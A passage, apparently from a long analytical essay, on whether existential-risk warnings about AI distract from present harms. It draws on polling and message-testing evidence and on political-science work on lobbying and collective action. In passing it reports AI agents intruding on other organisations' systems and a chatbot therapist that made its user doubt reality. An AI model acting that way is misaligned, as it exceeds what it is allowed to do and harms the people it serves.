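The camp's best-known charge against its rivals is that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harm that AI is already doing. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". An essay in Undark suggested that companies warn of a hypothetical threat because doing so costs them far less than fixing the problems they have already caused.

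Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and registered their hypotheses in advance. One group read five headlines and opening passages about existential threats, such as AI escaping human control. A second read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

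Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. The first experiment asked whether AI was capable of causing each outcome. The second asked how likely each was within ten years and how large its impact would be, and the third asked all three questions. Compared with the control group, people who had read about existential threats rated immediate harms as follows:

| Experiment | Participants | Change in ratings of immediate harms |
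|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 3,000 in the US | Capability up 0.18 on a 5-point scale |
| May 2024 | 1,500 in the US, 1,500 in the UK | Impact down 0.42 and likelihood up 0.36 on 10-point scales |
| June 2024 | 4,800 in the US | Impact up 0.11 and likelihood up 0.07 on 10-point scales; capability up 0.12 on a 5-point scale |

Only the rise in February was statistically significant after adjustment. The fall in perceived impact in May, the one result that supports the charge, just missed the 0.05 threshold (adjusted p = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger June experiment. The headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the 5-point scale. In every group in June, participants still thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

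The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people stop caring about bias or job losses. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on LessWrong, goes too far in treating them as a complete refutation of the charge. Participants saw a handful of headlines once and could rate every risk highly, whereas a legislator with time for one bill or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions. Hoes also made a limited claim, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

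In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) considered the distraction charge as it applies to institutions. They divided it into four supposed effects of talking about existential risk: more hype and investment, more influence for technology executives, corporate messages about the future, and laws aimed at future systems. For each, they asked whether the effect was real, whether the talk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. They found the charge largely unsupported. For example, ChatGPT's success explains the surge of investment better than fear of extinction does, and executives also dominated debates about tobacco and energy. But they accept that there may be some trade-offs, such as when removing biased material from training data reduces bias but may do little about existential risk.

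Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which has a stake in the dispute. The paper cited the California governor's decision to sign bills on deepfakes and veto one on catastrophic risk as evidence that politicians were not preoccupied with future dangers, but California and New York have since passed laws on catastrophic risk. New York's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out most discrimination. This does not prove that concern about catastrophe distracted legislators, because nobody has shown that they gave up a law on discrimination to pass these.

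*Whose Safety?* examined 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics papers. But the number of papers published each year nearly tripled over that period, so ethics research could have grown even as safety research overtook it. The paper also found that 78% of ethics papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 11% of safety papers. That difference is partly a result of the definitions, because a language model gave each paper a single label and research on discrimination counted as ethics.

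Müller and Spielkamp try to show influence on funders and politicians. They point out that Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research and that its fellowship programme placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This is evidence of money and access, but showing that present harms lost out would require a comparison with what Heinrich or the funders would otherwise have done.

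They make a stronger case about priorities. If future generations are almost limitless in number, even a 1% chance of saving them outweighs any injustice to people alive now. Max Tegmark came close to this view in a 2023 interview quoted in *Whose Safety?*, when he said that once everyone is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". However, fear of extinction does not depend on this arithmetic. Brennan points out that people who worry about AI generally expect it to arrive within decades. Someone who thinks it might kill them and their children has an ordinary reason to act, without considering future generations.

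### Abilities and hype

Parts of the camp have been wrong about what AI can do. According to the Undark essay, there was no obvious path from models that predict the next word to an AI that could evade every effort to contain it. In 2024, Melanie Mitchell, who is close to the camp on this question, called warnings that AI might destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative", as Swoboda and colleagues record. By late 2026, AI agents were finishing programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and had solved famous open problems in mathematics. Mythos had proved very good at finding software vulnerabilities. It is no longer reasonable to dismiss dangerous capabilities as a sales pitch, though these abilities do not prove that extinction is likely.

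Not everyone in the camp did so. Müller and Spielkamp say that they take long-term risks seriously and that highly capable models already need urgent regulation. Critics of hype also often object to how companies use their predictions. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that uncertainty about the future allows companies to present developing AGI as a moral duty. This criticism can be valid even if the technology works, and a model that can prove theorems may still produce unfair hiring decisions.

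More capable AI strengthens the camp's claim about power, since whoever controls it can do more with it. It also weakens the distinction between present and future harm, which the camp relies on when it calls future risks a distraction. A model that can help people break into computers is a danger now, and the safety-focused camp predicted this kind of danger.

### Research without an electoral machine

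The camp has changed how companies document their models and what researchers study, but it has little electoral organisation and had no super PAC in the 2026 midterm elections. Its members can answer that a movement does not need one, and that taking large donations would compromise a campaign against concentrated wealth. AI Now wants to work through existing movements, and groups from the camp backed the People's AI Action Plan, a rival to the White House's plan. Such alliances could bring in voters whom the camp cannot reach through conferences. But the people hostile to AI on a social network are not yet organised, and the camp's left-leaning identity may put off conservatives who share its distrust of the companies.

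### Does speaking for people give them a share?

The camp's concerns appear in a few of the frameworks that developers use to decide when a model is too dangerous. *Whose Safety?* notes that Nvidia's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and refers such cases to an independent ethics committee, while Cohere's includes discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. These provisions may well protect people, but the companies write the frameworks and the people at risk have no vote on them.

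Public criticism sometimes changes a product. In February 2024, Google took Gemini's image generator offline after it produced historically inaccurate and biased pictures, which the chief executive called unacceptable. But such criticism depends on people seeing the harm, so it usually comes too late to affect whether a company trains a model.

The camp could influence earlier decisions through the workers who label data, the writers whose books go into training, and the neighbours of new data centres, all of whom frontier AI affects before its release. Each group has something a developer needs, which gives it more bargaining power than a user who discovers a fault after release. But that power covers only labour, text or land, so none of these groups can decide how fast the company should proceed or what dangers the finished model may pose to everyone else.

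Some of the camp's remedies would include more people without giving them power over AI. Prospect recommends gathering more knowledge from marginalised people in the global South, citing an analysis that found a strong bias towards American and British sources in text from 15 million websites used to train AI. A model trained on their knowledge might serve them better, but its owner would still control it. Gebru and Torres address their call for narrower systems to researchers and practitioners. If these experts followed it, they would change the course of frontier AI on the public's behalf.

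It is also unclear who may speak for those affected. Researchers and advocacy groups choose their own causes, and the people they describe usually cannot replace them. AlgorithmWatch tries to address this by building "diverse input" into its assessments of how AI affects fundamental rights, and by calling for inclusive governance. Of the three camps, this one comes closest in principle to what the critics want, but the second step of their argument still holds in practice, because giving input does not give people authority. Müller and Spielkamp write that the future of AI will be decided in "parliaments, workplaces, and communities", but they do not say which of these could stop a training run.

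## What the public thinks, and what moves it to act

All three camps claim to protect people, most of whom belong to no camp. According to step 3 of the critics' argument, most of these people want something that the camps and parties could jointly support. Pollsters gathered much evidence about this in 2026, but most of it covers only what people think, not what moves them to act.

A poll records opinion, which is what people say when asked. Salience is how much an issue matters to them when they vote or act. Action is what they do, such as signing a petition, giving money or going to a meeting. A woman in Ohio might tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast, choose a senator because of grocery prices, and throw away a leaflet asking her to write to that senator about AI. Her opinion counts in favour of step 3, but the senator has little reason to care about it.

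### Five American polls

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls. Between 55% and 77% of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop.

| Pollster and dates (2026) | Sample | Question | Too fast, slow down or stop | By party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Whether US companies "should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", slow down on the same condition, keep the current pace or move faster | 77% | Not published |
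| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | 71% | Democrats 82%, Republicans 59%, independents 74% |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Whether AI technology in the US "is developing too fast, not developing fast enough", or at about the right pace | 64% | Democrats 76%, Republicans 54% |
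| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Whether Americans are adopting AI "too quickly, too slowly, or at about the right pace" | 59% | Democrats 64%, Republicans 54%, independents 60% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What US companies should do "with regard to the speed of A.I. research and development" | 55% | Democrats 68%, Republicans 41%, independents 58% |

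The highest and lowest figures come from polls taken about a week apart. Their margins of error are 3.5 and 2.5 points, so chance does not explain the 22-point gap, but the wording might. Quinnipiac added "until their safety can be evaluated", which gave people a reason for restraint and a point at which it would end. It gave no reason to carry on, such as keeping ahead of China. CBS News and YouGov listed the options without reasons or an end point. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted companies to stop and 14% were content with the current pace, compared with 12% and 37% in the CBS News poll.

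More important for a coalition is the gap between Republicans' concern about AI's pace and their support for slowing American companies down. In a YouGov poll for The Economist, 59% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In a YouGov poll for CBS News about two weeks later, only 41% wanted American companies to slow down or stop. The first poll covered registered voters and the second all adults, which could account for part of the difference. But people can dislike the pace of a technology and still not want their own country's companies to slow down. Trump had told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" only days before the CBS News poll.

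The parties may also be moving apart. In January, Democrats were 10 points more likely than Republicans to say AI was moving too quickly, and in the autumn polls they were 22 to 27 points more likely. Republican opinion about the pace had hardly changed, while Democrats had become more worried. This is weak evidence of a trend because Fox News asked about the use of AI and the others asked about its development. A widening gap would fit the midterm campaign, in which Democrats attacked the administration for resisting regulation.

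Alex Bores's new organisation commissioned a poll of 1,502 registered voters in September. Half said AI was moving too fast, a smaller share than in any of the five polls, although the sponsor would presumably have welcomed a higher figure. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports that Democratic and Republican voters agreed that the American public should decide AI's future, not billionaires in Silicon Valley. Few people would choose the billionaires if asked that way, and the answer leaves open whether the public should decide through Congress, a regulator or a direct vote.

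More people support rules for AI than support a slowdown. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found the 86% support for independent safety standards that Austin cites. A Reuters/Ipsos poll quoted in Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) also found that most voters wanted new regulations.

### Britain and the rest of Europe

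Britons think much as Americans do about the pace of AI. Stone's *The UK AI Compass* (2026) reports on a December 2025 YouGov survey of 2,911 adults, in which 65% said AI was advancing too fast and 2% said too slowly. In the same survey, 69% were more concerned than excited about AI's future, and 19% were more excited than concerned. Opinion has changed only slowly, however. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* found that the share of British adults who saw more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026.

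British support for regulating AI looks overwhelming. When Stone's survey asked people to choose between two statements, 85% agreed more with the one that began "We need strong laws to force companies to make AI safe and secure", while 10% preferred to trust companies to innovate responsibly. In a separate poll of 1,928 adults, reported in Global Government Forum's *Great public expectations*, 89% agreed that AI products "should not be rolled out until they are proved to be safe", even if that meant delay. Both questions probably exaggerate the consensus. The first gave no option to people who wanted a few narrow rules, and the second asked whether people agreed with a reasonable-sounding statement, which they tend to do. Still, the bias would have to be enormous to produce 85% against 10% from a public that was evenly split.

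In Britain, as in America, people with right-wing views are less worried about AI. NatCen (2025), which runs the British Social Attitudes survey, found that they were more likely to think the benefits of various uses of AI outweighed their concerns.

The best evidence for France, Germany and Poland comes from the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to interest the public in AI risk. In June 2025 it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of those countries and in the United States and Britain. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports combined results for the five countries. About 60% of respondents worried about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs, while 31% were confident that it would benefit humanity. 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did.

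Combined figures can hide large differences between countries. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite a 2025 Eurobarometer summary in which more than 60% of Europeans viewed AI and robotics at work positively and 84% wanted them managed carefully. They contrast this with American anxiety and note that European workers generally have stronger legal protection. The European results also show that many people who want rules for AI are not hostile to it.

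### How much AI weighs with voters

AI came last of the 13 issues that voters in the Bores poll said they cared about. The European and American respondents in the Seismic survey ranked it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

Polls about human extinction show most clearly how a question can make an issue seem salient. In September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about AI as a possible threat to human survival. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked Britons to name the three likeliest causes of human extinction in the next century, without suggesting any. It estimated that 9% of adults would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear and similar weapons. The surveys differ in country and year, and AI has advanced a great deal since 2024, so prompting does not explain the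 whole gap. But people can easily say they are concerned about a danger they would never have thought of unprompted.

Issue lists may also understate AI's importance, because people encounter it through other issues. Stone points to pricing algorithms, hiring tools and the systems that sort patients for appointments. In the same survey, 74% of Britons expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, so a voter who tells a pollster that jobs matter most may be thinking partly of AI. This poses a problem for the critics, because a politician could win over that voter by promising retraining, without addressing the development of frontier models.

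Stone goes further and says that anxiety about AI is "reshaping the electoral map", because people who have left the Labour Party since 2024 worry about AI more than those who stayed. That difference does not show that worry about AI made them leave. Voters who have lost faith in government may worry more about many things, and Diffusion acknowledges in the summary on its *UK AI Compass* website that AI "isn't the whole story".

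Voters may notice the AI industry's political spending more than its models. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reports a poll in which voters considered campaign money from AI interests worse than money from AIPAC, a pro-Israel lobby group.

### Six mindsets and five publics

Averages like these may combine people who want different things for different reasons. Two studies have tried to separate them.

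The UK AI Compass sorts Britons into six "mindsets", such as "Market Optimists" and "Hopeful Regulators", according to how concerned and how excited they are about AI, who they think will win and lose from it, and whether they think change is too fast. Stone says the mindsets predict policy views, voting and responses to messages better than any single demographic trait does. For policy views this is almost guaranteed, because Stone used people's attitudes to AI to form the groups, and people who are worried about AI tend to want more rules for it.

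Diffusion, which published the study, also understates how much demographics matter. Its website says that age, income and location reveal little about a person's view of AI. But the share who are excited minus the share who are concerned is −7 percentage points among men under 50 with degrees and −79 among women over 50 without them, so a campaign could learn a good deal by combining age, sex and education.

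The Seismic Foundation used a more elaborate method. Respondents placed themselves on 15 sliding scales, each running between two opposite statements about AI or the world. Analysts then:

- used principal component analysis to combine answers that tended to go together into a smaller set of scales, the first three of which captured 49% of the variation;
- fitted a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the respondents as a blend of overlapping clusters and estimates each person's probability of belonging to each one;
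- chose the number of clusters with the Bayesian Information Criterion, BIC = −2 log *L* + *k* log *n*, where *L* measures how well the model fits the answers, *k* is the number of parameters and *n* is the number of respondents.

Adding clusters always allows a closer fit but also raises *k*, so the lowest BIC, here at 20 clusters, marks a compromise between fit and simplicity. Seismic then chose five clusters whose members were more worried about some aspect of AI, or thought their jobs more exposed to it, and were more inclined to take civic action. These "five publics" are therefore promising audiences for a campaign and don't cover the whole population. Trippenbach and colleagues consider two of them, "Tech-Positive Urbanites" and "World Guardians", especially receptive.

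Neither study suggests that the public all thinks alike, but both found concerns that most people share. The essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites the Seismic survey's findings that 60% of people worry that AI will replace human relationships and 70% want humans to stay in control of decisions. In the UK AI Compass, 68% think the wealthiest households and corporations will gain most from AI. In the two mindsets whose members were most likely to switch parties, 96% and 94% supported strong safety laws.

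### Which messages move people

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, wanted to know why so much concern about AI leads to so little action. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where projects seek charitable grants, it planned to split a survey sample into eight groups and show them messages about different harms, such as job losses, AI warfare, surveillance and existential risk. It would then measure what people intended to do and whether they acted, for example by signing a petition.

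The experiment took place in Britain in March 2026 with 3,467 adults, who read about AI harms before researchers measured their willingness to act. Social Change Lab registered its plans in advance. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives these scores on the resulting index:

| Harm | Mobilisation score |
|---|---|
| Environmental harm | 100 |
| Job losses | 58 |
| Harm to relationships | 38 |
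| Human extinction | 14 |

The essay gives no formula for the index. The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that Social Change Lab set the strongest message at 100 and scaled the others to it. If so, the extinction message's score of 14 means that it did about a seventh as well as the environmental one, not that 14% of its readers were willing to act.

The index ranks messages by how far they move people, which may have little to do with the size of the danger. The 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* expected the most severe harms of the next five years to come from dangerous capabilities, competitive pressure, weapons and cyberattacks, centralised power, and false information. Environmental harm was not among these five, but the experts still gave it more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion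 in losses, even if people took practical steps to reduce the risk.

Public concern also predicts the message scores poorly. In Stone's survey, 32% of Britons were extremely concerned that AI might take control of nuclear weapons, and 30% that it might create bioweapons. Only 22% were extremely concerned about higher energy or water bills, the item closest to the environmental message.

By the end of the experiment, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, which shows that some would do more than state an intention. But the figure combines all participants, so it can't be used to tell which message produced the signatures, and signing takes only a moment. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes more demanding tests. Participants could donate part of their participation payment, or click repeatedly to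 raise money for an organisation, at three pence a click, up to £3.

Social Change Lab also found that anger was the only emotion that predicted action. This may not mean that campaigners can get people to act by making them angry. If the researchers did not vary anger separately from the subject of the message, people who were already politically active may have been both angrier and readier to sign. Participants also seemed readier to act on harms that were already happening and affected people they felt responsible for.

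An American test by Trippenbach and colleagues also put extinction last. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 people compared 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, they saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. This forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they might rate every message highly.

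Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, which were also the most consistent. Existential risk ranked last or second last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Mental health did poorly largely because of one unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality.

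The test did not include environmental harm, so it cannot confirm the top result in Social Change Lab's ranking. It also measured what people found compelling, not what they did. Focus group participants cared deeply about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, and seldom saw a political remedy. In LSE's *How climate movements can use social media*, people said gentle, polite climate messages would motivate them, but urgent instructions did better in a test on 350,000 people.

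### Why extinction moves few people

Trippenbach and colleagues think that three features of human psychology make people less likely to act on warnings about advanced AI. People avoid reminders of death, and become defensive when they cannot. They underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast that AI will soon improve itself faster and faster sounds unrealistic. They also engage more readily with information they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover. The death of a teenager who confided in a chatbot is easier to imagine, especially for a parent. Online searches for "AI regulation" rose when newspapers covered such a case in August 2025, after staying close to zero through the public appeals of 2023.

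The first explanation fits poorly with the study's own results. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they did better than messages about existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues also count *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, as a success in changing opinion, because many viewers remembered the Second World War and everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima. This is reasonable, but it means that a frightening message can work if people can picture the danger, which leaves the third explanation to account for most of the results.

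An older study described in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* supports the same conclusion. Its most compelling story, a hypothetical one about an identifiable future victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, beat real stories from the news. This counts against the view that only present harm can hold people's attention. In Wilson's pilot experiment, 79% of participants said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks after an average of three minutes with educational material. But people who have just read a warning may feel they ought to say they are more concerned, and the result doesn't show whether they would act.

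A simpler explanation is that many people don't believe extinction is likely. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves cite research in which the public judged catastrophic AI risks improbable. In the UK AI Compass, people likewise feared AI control of nuclear weapons and the creation of bioweapons but thought both remote. People may decline to march simply because they consider a danger remote, not because they are defending themselves against thoughts of death. Waging Nonviolence (2025) blames the weakness of the movement, which lacks charismatic leaders, compelling stories and money. It notes that even Geoffrey Hinton's warning about the end of humanity soon dropped out of the news.

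Better experiments could separate these explanations. If people mainly avoid thinking about death, an extinction message should leave them less willing to act than no message at all, but an experiment that only compares messages can't detect this. If people don't believe the warning, it should work much better on those who think the danger is probable. If the message is too abstract, a vivid scenario with a named victim and a clear request should remove much of its disadvantage. If such a message did as well as one about jobs, Trippenbach and colleagues would be wrong about extinction messages in general.

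Over several months in 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta intruded on other organisations' systems. These incidents may also test whether people respond to dangers they can picture. If they do, warnings about loss of control should work better after the incidents than they did in 2025. Earlier trends in public concern are little help here because accounts of them conflict. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* quotes a Seismic finding that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years, while Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, describe it as steady at around 60% in various polls.

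Even if the psychology is right, campaigners do not need to hide the risk of extinction. ControlAI reached lawmakers by talking about it directly, and Hoes and Gilardi found no good evidence that reading about it makes people care less about other harms.

### Demands that cross party lines

Independent safety standards have the best claim to be a demand that both American parties' voters share. Quinnipiac's overall figure of 86% is high enough to show support in both parties without a breakdown by party. If Republicans made up 30% of the sample and accounted for all of the 14% who did not support the standards, 16 of every 30 Republicans, or 53%, would still have supported them. Such standards could govern frontier development if they required outside tests before a company trained or released a model, but they could also require little more than the disclosure that state laws already mandate.

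A slowdown would directly affect frontier development, but Republicans in the CBS News poll did not support one. A majority of them might support a pause tied to safety tests, since total support was much higher with Quinnipiac's wording. Opposition to superintelligence is just as relevant, and *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of American voters oppose companies building it. That majority is too narrow to imply that the parties agree.

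In Britain, 78% want the AI Security Institute or a similar body to have real powers to make AI systems safe. Those powers would apply to frontier models if they included stopping a release. Reining in the "unchecked power" of American technology billionaires has 63.5% support, including 90% of Green voters, 73% of Labour voters and 55% of voters for Reform, a right-wing populist party. Diffusion calls this a bipartisan view, though support among Conservatives is 47%. Reining in that power could mean anything from a tax to public control of training, and supporters might disagree about which they want. They would also have to rely on a government that 80% of the public do not trust to control AI.

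Many of the demands that most readily move people to act have little to do with how companies develop frontier models. Two thirds of Britons want tighter restrictions on children's use of AI, and 70% want companies to get permission from creators and pay them for work used in training. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a May 2026 Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed data centres near their communities. Copyright rules could make training more expensive and local opposition could delay construction, but neither would determine how companies test dangerous models or when they release them.

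Step 3 is therefore strongest for the general principle that someone other than the developer should check whether frontier AI is safe. The polls do not show that people would agree on who should do the checking, what should happen when a model fails, or whether American companies should wait if Chinese companies did not. A pollster could test this by describing an actual bill, and the best arguments against it, to voters of both parties.

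## Why majority opinion does not become policy by itself

Most Americans tell pollsters that someone other than the developer should check whether frontier AI is safe, yet no federal law requires such a check. In Step 4 of their argument, the critics explain this gap by claiming that an unorganised majority loses to organised money. Political scientists have argued about that claim since the 1960s. Their work supports a narrower one, that organised money has the greatest advantage on issues that few people follow.

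### Why large groups stay unorganised

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people with a common interest will not necessarily act on it. Everyone in a group benefits from a favourable law, including those who did nothing to win it, and one person's help rarely decides the result, so a self-interested person leaves the work to others. Olson thought this would happen "even when there is unanimous agreement in a group about the common good".

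Suppose a safety rule would cost each of five AI companies $200 million a year and be worth $8 a year to each of 250 million adults. The public would gain $2 billion a year and the companies would lose $1 billion. A company that can cut the rule's chances by ten percentage points saves $20 million a year on average, so it can sensibly spend $5 million on lobbyists. An adult who spends an evening writing to a senator has almost no effect on the outcome, and would gain only $8 a year even if the letter decided it.

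The encyclopedia entry *collective action* (Olson, 2008) says a group can overcome the collective action problem if it is small enough for its members to bargain with one another, like the five companies, or if it has "selective incentives", which reward or punish people according to whether they contribute. Some trade unions make membership a condition of employment, and farm organisations have collected dues through the cooperatives that farmers already use. When one member wants the result much more than the others do, that member may also pay for everyone. The pro-regulation side in American elections fits this pattern fairly well, since it relies on Anthropic and a few other large donors. The 55 organisations behind New York's RAISE Act avoided the problem in another way, because they had already done most of the work of recruiting their members.

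Olson's theory of collective action assumes self-interest, and he thought it of little use for studying philanthropic groups. Someone who campaigns out of fear for their children is not deciding whether to give up an evening for $8. But even a person who expects AI to kill everyone can see that one more letter will hardly change the chance of that happening.

Olson also denied that business always wins. A single industry can often get a tax break or a tariff because few others are paying attention. But business as a whole has the usual problems of a large group, and it had failed to stop progressive taxation and welfare laws.

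### Quiet and noisy politics

The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in 1960 that the outcome of a conflict often depends on whether someone manages to widen it, according to the student notes in Wikisum's *Schattschneider*. The side that is winning a private dispute wants to keep it private, while the losing side looks for allies among the onlookers. The handbook chapter *E. E. Schattschneider* calls these strategies the "privatization" and "socialization" of issues. Socialization can happen quickly. For example, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, 16 members of Congress contacted Alex Bores within about a week, as Bores told Gioino.

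*Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011) applies a similar idea to company managers, based on a study of the rules on corporate control in several countries, including France, Germany and Japan. Culpepper concluded that managers' organisations lose their disproportionate influence as the public cares more about an issue. When few people care, managers benefit from their skill at lobbying and from legislators' willingness to defer to them, which Culpepper considers more important advantages than campaign donations.

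Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, argues that governments favour business when they hand a question to a committee of experts, because companies appoint or employ many of the experts. People with less money can win by drawing media coverage to an issue. But the public can follow only a few issues at a time, and coverage checks power only if people see the same news.

An essay in American Affairs cites Mark A. Smith's study of the US Chamber of Commerce, one of the country's biggest spenders on lobbying. Across more than 2,000 issues, the Chamber tended to lose unless public opinion was on its side. The issues that unite business are often prominent, so politicians have to think about voters.

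### The study of 1,779 policies

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page produced the best-known evidence that ordinary people have little influence. Gilens had collected survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about 1,779 possible changes in US policy. He estimated support for each change at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years. In their 2014 article, he and Page added the positions of 43 powerful interest groups and estimated the effect of each group's preferences while holding the others constant. The estimates were 0.76 for people at the 90th percentile, 0.56 for interest groups and 0.03 for people at the 50th percentile, which is effectively zero. Many journalists concluded that America was an oligarchy, but Bashir (2015) notes that the word came from the press coverage, not from Gilens and Page.

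The main difficulty is that average and affluent people mostly want the same things. Their levels of support for the 1,779 policies have a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together perfectly. *When do the Rich Win?*, by Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, found that majorities of the two groups agreed on 89.6% of the policies. On the other 185, the affluent got their way 98 times and average people 87 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The affluent did somewhat better at getting new policies passed. The government adopted 37% of the changes that only the affluent favoured, compared with 26% of those that only average people favoured. People on low incomes did worse than both groups.

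Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, identifies a further problem. Gilens had tried to get round the overlap by looking only at policies on which support among rich and poor differed by more than ten points. Enns shows that this can produce Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of two groups disappears when someone combines them. These invented figures show how:

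| Who likes the policy more | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rich | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| The rich | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| The poor | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| The poor | 70% | 50% | 40% |

Within each pair of policies, the one with 20 points more support among the poor has a chance of adoption that is 10 percentage points higher. But across all four policies, the chance averages 40% whether 30%, 50% or 70% of the poor are in favour, so the poor seem to have no influence, while the rich still seem to have some.

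However, the same figures would also result if the government ignored the poor and the chance of adoption were 15% plus half the support among the rich. Enns finds the same ambiguity in simulations based on the real data, and concludes that it is impossible to tell from the data whether policy responds to any one income group. He also finds that the 2014 estimates depend heavily on an assumption about survey errors. When he treats the public as a single group, its opinion predicts policy at least as well as the positions of business groups.

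In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated …”?* (Gelman, 2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman asked Enns whether this changes the political conclusion much, since most people already took "the rich rule" as a relative statement. Enns replied that it matters a great deal to would-be campaigners, because the public could do nothing if politicians consistently ignored most voters.

In *The Insufficiency of “Democracy by Coincidence”*, Gilens (2015) defends his conclusion against an earlier critique. He accepts that ordinary people often get the policies they want, but says this may be only because richer people want them too. The distinction matters for frontier AI because, if Anthropic's donations helped pass a law that most voters also wanted, voters would get the law without necessarily having influenced it.

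The study is limited as evidence about AI in two ways. Its "affluent" were people at the 90th percentile of income, which was about $155,000 for a family in 2022. Enns compares them to a couple who both teach in public schools in Bakersfield, California. We can infer little from their opinions about the influence of an AI billionaire, which could be far greater. The study also covered only policies that pollsters had asked about, so it left out most of the quiet decisions where Culpepper would expect companies to do best.

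### What lobbying figures show about AI

Campaigners count 3,570 registered federal lobbyists working on AI in Washington. In Britain, they count more than 530 ministerial-level meetings with AI companies and their allies, who outnumbered other groups by 8.7 to 1. Campaign money is also lopsided. Leading the Future is a $125 million super PAC, while Public First Action, which backed Bores, had $20 million from Anthropic, according to Gioino. Bores's group, Who Decides, had raised $10 million by September.

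These figures show who has access, which is a poor measure of influence. A lobbyist registered to work on AI may represent a hospital or a union, or may spend very little time on the subject. A tally of meetings also omits what people asked for. It would count Sam Altman's appearances before two Senate committees equally as access for OpenAI, although he asked the first to regulate his industry in May 2023 and told the second two years later that requiring government approval would be "disastrous".

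Campaign spending is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Gioino reports that outside groups spent over $40 million on the race that Bores lost. Most of that money did not come from Leading the Future, so nobody can tell from the totals whether the super PAC caused his defeat.

Such counts also leave out influence that requires no lobbying. Culpepper describes how every recent Irish government, regardless of party, had to consider the demands of Silicon Valley companies because the economy relied on their investment. A government that expects AI to bring growth or military power may likewise avoid upsetting a developer that has not lobbied it.

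The changes to New York's RAISE Act are better evidence. Before it became law, the bill lost both its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and its requirement for outside evaluation. The public could easily follow whether New York would get an AI safety law, but few people would have noticed which clauses were removed. This fits Culpepper's theory, though the governor and legislators may also have had their own reasons for the changes.

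### The example of gun control

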